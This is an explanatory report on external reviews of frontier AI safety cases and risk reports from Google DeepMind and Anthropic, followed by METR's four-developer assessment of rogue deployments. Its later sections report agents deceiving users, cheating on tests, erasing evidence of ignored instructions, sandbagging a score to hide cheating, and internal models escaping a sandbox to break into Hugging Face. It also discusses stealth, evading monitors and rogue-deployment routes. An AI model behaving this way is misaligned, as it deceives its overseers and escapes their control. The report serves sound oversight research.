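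The same report describes this approach as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind was therefore using the inability argument to discount a worrying result before setting any. The argument did have some independent support from separate tests of research sabotage, in which outside evaluators found Gemini 3 Pro more capable than earlier Gemini models but inconsistent at complex, multi-step tasks. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI research inside the company.

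### The reviewers and Assurance 2.0

Most of the review's seven authors belonged to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and one came from SaferAI. Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

They read the safety case, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an earlier company paper on its approach to safety. Before the project began, Phuong clarified what the main claim was meant to cover. Google DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. (Google separately took part in METR's assessment of four AI developers.)

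Google's public documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro had already drawn complaints. The company first published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing a preview of the model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers objected that the card contained no substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. A spokesperson defended the company in a statement to Fortune.

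The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, developed with John Rushby. It aims for a state in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers' work can be set out in five steps:

1. They restate the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. They also establish which system, setting and kind of harm the main claim covers.
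2. They test each inference by asking whether the supporting claims, if true, would be enough to establish the claim above them. Two reviewers each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument and then criticised the other's work.
3. They look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A counterexample contradicts a claim directly. Other defeaters leave the claim possibly true but remove the support for it, as when a model may have failed a test on purpose. A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or by narrowing the claim.
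4. They weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
5. They judge the remaining doubt. For every defeater that the developer has not answered, someone must estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

Low scores can be weak evidence that a model lacks situational awareness. Suppose that a model without it would fail a test 95% of the time, and that a model with it would still fail 60% of the time because it handles tools badly. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Someone who initially put the probability that the model lacks awareness at 50% should raise it to about 61% after seeing a failure. The reviewers used verbal ratings instead of publishing numbers like these, because they thought the probabilities too subjective. They admitted that the exercise was useful mainly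 because it forced them to examine the evidence closely.

Google DeepMind had listed many of the defeaters itself, including that its tests might be too specific and its human comparison scores too few and noisy. But it had not estimated the resulting risks or explained why it accepted them, so the case was incomplete under the rules of Assurance 2.0.

### How much stealth would a model need?

The reviewers' objection to the stealth requirement concerns a foundational premise of the case. Google DeepMind's diagram of its argument includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues looked for that evidence and found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

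The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one change to a powerful system got past ordinary controls without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

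The comparison also assumes that staff will oversee AI systems at least as closely as employees, and that similar oversight will be about as effective for both. Google DeepMind had itself questioned this, because an AI can act faster than people and produce more code than they can review, and a company has a financial incentive to spend less on checking. The reviewers added that human overseers get tired and come to trust a system that usually works. They also cited a Google DeepMind test in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

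Google DeepMind's test results could be right that Gemini falls short of top human-level stealth, but its conclusion that Gemini is safe could still be wrong, because a model might be able to cause severe harm with less stealth than that.

The reviewers suggested several ways to close the gap. The company could restrict the claim to a setting with specified oversight, and treat the case as void wherever that oversight is missing. It could show how well its human reviewers and automated monitors perform under realistic, adversarial conditions, and show that the layers of oversight do not all fail together. Or it could lower the threshold at which it considers stealth dangerous and test Gemini against the new threshold.

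The objection is stronger than its two counterexamples. Both were accidents, whereas most of Google DeepMind's paper concerns deliberate, covert harm. The reviewers understood that the company intended its main claim to cover severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so accidents do count against the claim as worded. But the case never defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", a standard that even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet. The lack of evidence about oversight is a more serious problem, and it does not depend on either example.

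### Other gaps in the case

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. They were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Google Cloud. The potential for harm, and therefore the strength of evidence needed, depends heavily on the scope of deployment.

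The case also did not specify which system it covered. Google DeepMind mostly tested the model on its own, but staff may use it with tools, stored memory and detailed instructions, which can supply information the model would otherwise have to infer. Barrett and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that showing the model lacked one ability was enough, and wanted Google DeepMind to show that it lacked both.

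The tests also covered less than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to notice that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. Most of the tests take place in a single session and would miss awareness that builds over time. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought two gave meaningful support to Google DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performs poorly on these tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use.

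Sandbagging could undermine even the narrower finding. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports some evaluation awareness in Gemini, which a model would need, among other things, to sandbag, but which is not evidence of sandbagging.

Statistics also limit what such tests can establish. The reviewers noted that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion. If a model fails a stealth challenge in all 50 attempts, the number Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro, its true success rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent. Ruling out a success rate above one in a billion at the same confidence level would take about three billion failed attempts.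 No developer could meet that standard through testing alone, so the reviewers wanted other kinds of evidence, including about the company's procedures and safety culture.

Google DeepMind expected the case to remain valid for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors over about four months. But the company was trying to improve abilities such as planning and awareness of context, because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to name the results that would invalidate the case, instead of relying on a date.

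The reviewers identified some routes to harm that require no scheming. Even if every model is well aligned, staff who hand too much AI research to models might no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. An employee might give an agent far more access than its task requires. A misaligned model might weaken the safety tools that the company will use to assess a later, more capable model. The reviewers thought this last route was circular because the company would be relying on AI to build the defences against AI.

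The outside reviewers noted, but did not develop, the objection that the case concerns Gemini's ability to scheme and not its inclination to do so. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which bears on inclination, reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. It attributes the sabotage it observed largely to excessive role-playing and excessive pursuit of assigned goals. These findings do not show a lasting hidden aim, but they make the argument from inability more important for the newer models.

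### How the reviewers would run a review

Barrett and colleagues wrote the paper partly to advise future reviewers, and much of their advice is about forming independent judgements. Each reviewer should read the case alone before the group discusses it. The team should work out how the system could cause harm, and where the case is weakest, before reading the developer's views on either. Reviewers should also try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe. One way is to write a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not justified its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues wrote three, which challenge Google DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation.

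They asked developers to:

- state which decision the case supports, which system and setting it covers, and what would invalidate it;
- supply the engineering records that are normal in other safety-critical industries, such as a log of hazards, a target for acceptable risk and an estimate of the risk that remains;
- let trusted reviewers run tests, inspect logs and watch the monitoring in operation where possible;
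- say when they have withheld evidence, and what part it plays in the argument;
- answer objections over several rounds.

Closer contact would have saved the reviewers work. They could have rejected the case early for its unclear scope and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent much of their time developing their own definition of harm and list of risks, and an eleven-part model of how Google might deploy Gemini.

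### What the reviewers could not learn from documents

Using only published documents, the reviewers found that the main claim was broader than the evidence, that several tests measured the same thing and that some cited papers did not support the point at issue. Anyone can check these criticisms against the same documents, but outsiders cannot check the private answers that changed METR's mind about parts of Anthropic's report.

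The reviewers could not find out how Google actually oversees Gemini, whether the missing engineering records exist, or whether the model had held back during tests. They rated the plausibility of each route to harm using general knowledge of software companies, without inspecting Google's systems. They usually acknowledged this, but at one point they stated that Google DeepMind used no measures against sandbagging, when they could have known only that the published material described none. They also could not have made a discovery like METR's about Claude's training, because that discovery depended on Anthropic's answers.

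The reviewers' standard also affects how to read their verdict. Some of the faults they list are departures from the rules of a method that one of them helped create. They judged the case as the basis for a high-stakes deployment decision, though Google DeepMind may not have intended it for that use. They said the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to the company. The review gives good reason to doubt that Google DeepMind had proved its claim, but little evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

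The paper does not record any comments from Google DeepMind on the draft, and no public reply is known. Six days before the date on the review, the company changed its rules in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adding a formal "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness below the critical levels that call for a safety case. If a model reaches the tracked level, the company must assess the remaining risk before external release or high-risk internal use. A model that reaches no tracked or critical level counts as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it should lack the necessary abilities. The timing does not show that the review prompted the change, but the quality of tests for these abilities matters more now that the company's rules for accepting risk include the argument from inability.

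Google DeepMind has also announced monitoring for its later model Gemini 4 Argon that covers the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop it when necessary. This safeguard could still work if the inability argument failed. To judge how well it works, reviewers would need the kind of operational evidence that Barrett and colleagues asked for.

The reviewers worried that publishing their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Google DeepMind received a detailed critique because it had published a detailed argument, while a company that publishes only a short model card gives critics much less to examine. To reduce this risk, the reviewers tied their objections to evidence and praised Google DeepMind's openness. They also recommended that organisations, rather than named employees, author safety cases used for deployment decisions, partly because people find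 such criticism uncomfortable. These measures may make criticism easier to accept, but while publication remains voluntary, developers can avoid such review by publishing less.

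## METR's finding that a "very low" risk claim was not supported

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers all of the company's models and several kinds of catastrophe. It rates the risk from automated research and development "very low", slightly lower than the "very low but not negligible" it gives sabotage. The argument about automated research takes up five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

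METR published its assessment of those five pages, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in May 2026. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Most of the dispute concerns a survey of 16 employees.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic feared that automated research could bring other risks sooner and give a government a self-reinforcing lead in AI, which it might turn into military power. The company also feared that models with dangerous goals might come to do most of the work in fields such as robotics or cyberwarfare. Its best guess was that automated research was the AI threat most likely to transform the world, but its staff could not agree on how likely such harm was.

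The argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind has six steps:

1. Harm on this scale becomes plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so a model's ability there serves as an early proxy for its ability to automate other fields.
3. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic cannot automate all of the company's AI research.
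4. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher, according to the company's research tests, its monitoring for acceleration and, above all, its staff survey.
5. Opus 4.6 is therefore not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, and Anthropic's other models are weaker.
6. The risk of catastrophe is therefore very low, and would be even if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

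Anthropic first said its finding about full automation was sufficient to consider the risk "low for the time being". By the end of the argument, it rated the risk "very low" without having presented further evidence.

The evidence for step 4 comes mostly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had designed its research tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

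| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark | Solved 21.24 on average, just short of the threshold of 22.5 |
| Internal research suite 1: improving machine-learning code and training small models | Passed the thresholds on most tasks |
| Internal research suite 2: scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | Scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic could rule the ability out |
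| Monitoring the pace of improvement across Anthropic's models | Fairly steady exponential progress over about a year, an estimate in which Anthropic had low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | By Anthropic's count, nobody thought the model met the threshold |

In one test from the first suite, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up low-level computer code, and estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, more than the model's own limits, might be holding back some of the model's ability.

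Anthropic also found some reassuring evidence when it looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6. The model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It saw a high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

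With most of the tests no longer informative, the conclusion rested primarily on the survey.

### What the staff were asked

The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles in this one. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, though it recognised that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions earlier than the final model.

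At first, 11 of the 16 said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their views. It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of 16.

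Staff also estimated how much the model raised their own productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. They commented that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and some had seen it finish a week-long task in under a day with some guidance. But they also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

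Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would change its conclusion. It broadly expected a model over the threshold to receive many, from staff in most or all of its research areas.

### METR's access

METR began its review on March 6, when Anthropic sent a non-public supplement to a small METR team. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, some monitoring results and an internal review of the risk report. The team could again question Anthropic's staff, and it drew on non-public material from its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

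Some of METR's criticisms depended on this access, because nobody outside Anthropic could otherwise have known the survey's title or that one respondent had never answered the main question. Other weaknesses were visible to anyone who read the system card. Before METR published its review, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had objected to the question's wording and asked how many positive answers would have compelled Anthropic to act. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing level of protection.

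METR again graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and found none critical.

### The objections to the survey

The answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have chosen whether they thought the chance was one in a thousand or 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue because the answers left the probability anywhere between 0% and 50%. thezvi had argued that a respondent who gave even a 10% chance should count against the company's conclusion, since the company had to rule the threshold out, not just judge it unlikely.

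METR's next significant objection, based on its own research, was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

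The trial had the same number of participants as Anthropic's survey but could support firmer conclusions, because the researchers compared measured times on many randomly assigned tasks. The trial bears on the survey because developers' estimates of how AI had affected their speed on work they had just finished differed from the measured effect by about 39 percentage points. It does not show that Opus 4.6 slows anyone down, since the developers used much weaker models from early 2025.

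The developers in the trial had overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, their answers overstate what Opus 4.6 can do, and the "unlikely" answers become more reassuring. But the survey required a harder judgement than the trial did, because respondents had to forecast how well the model would perform with tools that did not yet exist. METR was especially sceptical that people could do this for a model they had not used much. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup on one task, which suggests that respondents could easily guess too low.

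METR had a minor objection to the wording of Anthropic's survey, which it thought could nudge staff towards understating the model's abilities. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the stricter level of protection that Anthropic's policy then attached to the threshold. In an opening statement, Anthropic told staff that their answers were among the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it inappropriate to tell staff the survey's purpose.

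A positive result would have required less of Anthropic than the title suggests. Crossing the threshold would have called for a level of security that the company already had and a written case about misalignment risks, which it was already preparing as its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

The follow-up conversations could have biased the result in the same direction. Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied higher risk, so it would not have learned if any of the other 11 had misread the question or would have become less confident on reflection. METR also noted that an employee might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It considered this minor because it saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries of what they said.

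METR also found a more serious problem with those summaries. One of the five had never gone on to say the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had counted this response as a negative and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR called this a miscount and rated it a significant issue. An accurate summary would have reported 15 negative answers, some given only after follow-up, and one missing answer.

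Finally, METR thought 16 responses was a small sample, but rated this a minor issue. A larger sample would not have improved the answer options or the framing, or made the forecast easier.

### How little sixteen answers can exclude

The calculation here, which does not come from METR or Anthropic, uses the survey's numbers to illustrate how much uncertainty remains. It treats the respondents as a random sample of the company's technical staff, although they were not.

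Suppose that a share *p* of all technical staff would answer yes. The chance that none of *n* randomly chosen people says yes is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 16 people and no positive answers, the bound is 17.1%. So even on Anthropic's count, the survey could not rule out that about one in six of the company's technical staff thought the model probably met the threshold. The bound rises if the answers are counted differently. When some answers are positive, the bound is the share of staff at which a survey would find that few or fewer only 5% of the time.

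| How to count the answers | Positive answers | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published summary | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Treating the missing answer as positive | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before any follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

The missing answer makes little difference if Anthropic leaves it out, but more if the person meant yes. The follow-up conversations matter far more. Before them, the survey was compatible with most staff believing that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but afterward it was not. If half of staff had held that view, the chance of 16 negative answers in a row would have been one in 65,536.

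The survey therefore gives fair support to the modest claim that most technical staff did not expect the model to replace an entry-level colleague within three months, but it cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. Anthropic would have needed 299 people to answer, and all of them to say no, to bring the bound down to 1%. Even that would have measured only how many people held an opinion, and all 299 could have been wrong about the model.

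### Acceleration without full automation

Two more of METR's significant objections concern the argument itself and would stand even if the survey had been perfect.

Anthropic tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress before it can fully automate research, and that this could lead to the same harms. In METR's example, models do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people still choose the research direction.

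If carrying out the work takes 90% of the time in a research project and deciding what to do takes 10%, AI that carries out the work ten times as fast would cut the project to 19% of its former time, even with no change in the time spent on decisions. The project would go more than five times as fast, provided it did not run short of computing power, even though AI had not replaced the people who direct it. A safety case based only on whether the model can replace those people would not account for this speedup.

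Anthropic did consider acceleration to some extent. Its industry-wide recommendations apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic stated that its own models fell short of this. But it based that conclusion on an analysis almost entirely about full automation. The evidence most relevant to acceleration came from monitoring its models' progress, and Anthropic described this monitoring as early-stage.

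Staff also reported in the survey that Opus 4.6 had doubled the typical respondent's output. If that was accurate, acceleration short of full automation deserved serious attention. Otherwise, staff had misjudged the model's effect on their own work, and their answers about replacing an entry-level researcher are also less reliable. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy addresses METR's point, since a model can now cross the threshold through dramatic acceleration alone.

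METR also objected to the argument's use of AI research as a proxy for other fields. The conclusion covers automated research in any field, including weapons and cybersecurity, so Anthropic needed to show that AI research is likely to become dangerous first. METR thought this was probably correct but found no explicit argument for it. It suggested evidence that could help, such as comparisons between models and human experts in different fields, or accounts from specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the question in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons.

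### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the argument for that conclusion was inadequate. It assessed the main claims separately, and also agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. The only claim it rated "uncertain" was that being far from full automation was enough, by itself, to make the risk low.

To reach its own conclusion, METR relied substantially on evidence from outside the risk report:

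- METR had measured the length of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models could complete. It had done this work for other purposes, with its own tasks.
- It had seen early results for Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode, another test of programming ability.
- The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and no credible report had emerged of the model substantially automating any field of science that could pose such risks.

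Anthropic also sent METR private information about how staff used the model, its scores on an index of general capability and examples of its mistakes. METR found this information meaningful, but not enough to establish a very low risk without the outside evidence. If METR had needed to rely on the risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have requested much more information and, if the answers were not good enough, classified some of its objections as critical.

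METR's own measurements are the strongest part of this outside evidence, because another organisation produced them by a different method. The public record is weaker evidence about AI research than about biology or robotics. If Opus 4.6 had begun to automate biology or robotics, academic and commercial users would probably have noticed and talked about it, but many of the people best placed to automate AI research work for companies that keep their methods secret.

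None of this evidence covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished its review. METR said that neither the risk report's claims nor its review applied to that model.

### The original review and the updated one

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. It sent two finished versions on April 27. The original assesses the risk report as it stood on that date, and the updated review assumes Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR published both on May 8 and recommended that readers use the original.

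METR expected small corrections. Anthropic would clarify that one respondent had never directly answered the main question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements that staff had been asked to imagine. Without that word, readers could think that staff had doubted the model even with much better tools, which the survey did not support.

These changes removed one significant objection and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor. They made the summary of the survey accurate but did not improve the survey or the reasoning based on it, so METR's verdict is the same in both versions.

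Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either of them because it and METR were still piloting the process. A nondisclosure agreement also let it redact sensitive information. Anthropic used neither power. It had allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

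For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and a fuller account of how long each respondent had used the model. It also wanted an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a question that let respondents name any percentage. It urged Anthropic to report evidence that does not depend on opinion and might give earlier warning, such as changes in its algorithmic efficiency and its spending on AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and was less confident in its assessment than before, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull.

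## METR's assessment of four developers at once

On May 19, 2026, eleven days after publishing its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR published its own risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on it.

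METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without human knowledge or approval, and how well it would survive the company's security and monitoring. Anthropic had listed a similar event among its nine pathways to catastrophe for Claude Opus 4. Rogue deployments matter for self-improvement because agents doing AI research are close to large amounts of computing power and to the code of future models.

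### From one document to whole companies

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR started from the company's argument and looked for flaws in it. This time METR gathered the evidence and built the argument itself, so a developer could not narrow the assessment by omitting a subject from its own document. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had set out a plan to assess each company as an entity, repeat the exercise periodically, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

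A company-level assessment can cover things that tests of a model miss. The same agent may pose little risk at a company that restricts its permissions and reads its logs, and more at a company that does neither. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) makes this point, and adds that companies may use their most powerful models heavily without ever selling them. If assessments wait for a product release, such models would be assessed late or not at all.

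Periodic assessments can also go out of date quickly, because a company may start using a stronger model the day after the assessment ends. According to 80,000 Hours, METR did not say whether it had tested Claude Mythos Preview. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

METR also continued to review single documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

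### The procedure

The pilot went through these stages:

1. METR negotiated an agreement with each company.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes as it works.
3. Each company supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
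4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Until it approved any, it could leave the pilot without a public announcement.
6. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

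The companies could withhold facts but had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free usage.

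### What METR concluded

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that in February and March 2026, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust.

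METR believed that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes this passage and METR's warning that the risk could increase rapidly without stronger alignment, security and monitoring.

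"Plausibly" expresses a judgement about what agents could have done, not a claim that any had done it. 80,000 Hours dropped the word in its summary and wrote that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies. METR's reassurance applies where a company is actively investigating or trying to shut the agents down, and is weaker for a company that has not noticed anything wrong.

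### Claims about ability

METR's findings weakened a claim Anthropic had relied on for Claude Opus 4, that models are too unreliable to do long stretches of engineering alone. By early 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR based this on information from the companies, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public evidence of how AI performs in practice. One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

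The findings gave more support to the claim that models are poor at scheming. Agents performed significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. In METR's separate red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, the company's best internal models scored near chance when asked which plans for subverting the company's monitoring would be effective. Agents also struggled with harmless open-ended work. In a test described by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs.

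Google DeepMind had used Gemini's weak stealth as a main reason to consider it safe. METR's conclusion supports that reasoning for a large rogue deployment that has to survive an investigation, but not for a small one, which METR thought plausible despite the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues had objected that a model might do serious damage with less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed. METR's finding shows that the stealth a model needs depends on what it is trying to do, but it does not prove their objection right, since a small rogue deployment is not in itself severe harm.

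### Claims about goals

Developers often report that they have found no sign of dangerous goals in a model. METR's evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

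The report documents 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents come from public documents, private disclosures by the companies, and METR's own tests, on which agents cheated. In one, described by Futurism, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. In another, a model that had obtained the answer key to its task submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating.

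This behaviour means an agent could have a motive for a rogue deployment even if it has no lasting hidden aim. An agent running out of computing power might take more just to finish its assignment. A safety case that rules out only coherent, long-term goals would not cover this motive.

The rate of cheating depends heavily on how hard the task is. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time. Companies report much lower rates in the documents they publish with their models, and 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to the difficulty of the tasks. If a model cheated on 80% of very hard tasks and 1% of ordinary ones, and very hard tasks made up 2% of a company's tests, the company would report an overall rate of about 2.6%. That figure would be accurate, but it would badly understate how much cheating to expect on unsolved research problems,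 which are often very hard.

METR gave little weight to standard tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. A model may recognise that it is being tested, an objection METR had already raised about Opus 4.6. Incidents from real work largely avoid this problem, but they include only misbehaviour that someone caught and, in some cases, that a company chose to disclose.

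### Claims about oversight

METR found good support for the claim that monitoring a model's written reasoning is likely to work for now. The most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. Information about their design showed that no company's most capable model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also compared performance with and without written reasoning on four benchmarks and drew on experiments about how misleading the reasoning can be.

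Part of this support depends on trusting the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 turned out to be unreliable. Even an honest statement may be wrong if the company's staff do not know everything that happened in training.

METR was less convinced by the claim that existing monitors would stop a misbehaving agent. Monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and METR did not consider them secure against a skilled attacker. It thought current models would find them very hard to defeat, partly because the models have to reason in writing about what they are doing. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan better or to reason less openly.

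METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the versions involved. The break-in does not directly test METR's forecast, because it was not a hidden deployment inside a developer. But it fits the pattern of agents breaking rules to do well on a task, and it happened before any product release that might have prompted an assessment.

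### How much more do people get done with AI?

METR (2026) had addressed a separate question, how much AI increases the output of technical staff, in a survey published on May 11. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. They were not a sample of staff at the four companies, and METR found most of them through GitHub, academic directories, social media, and its own staff and their contacts.

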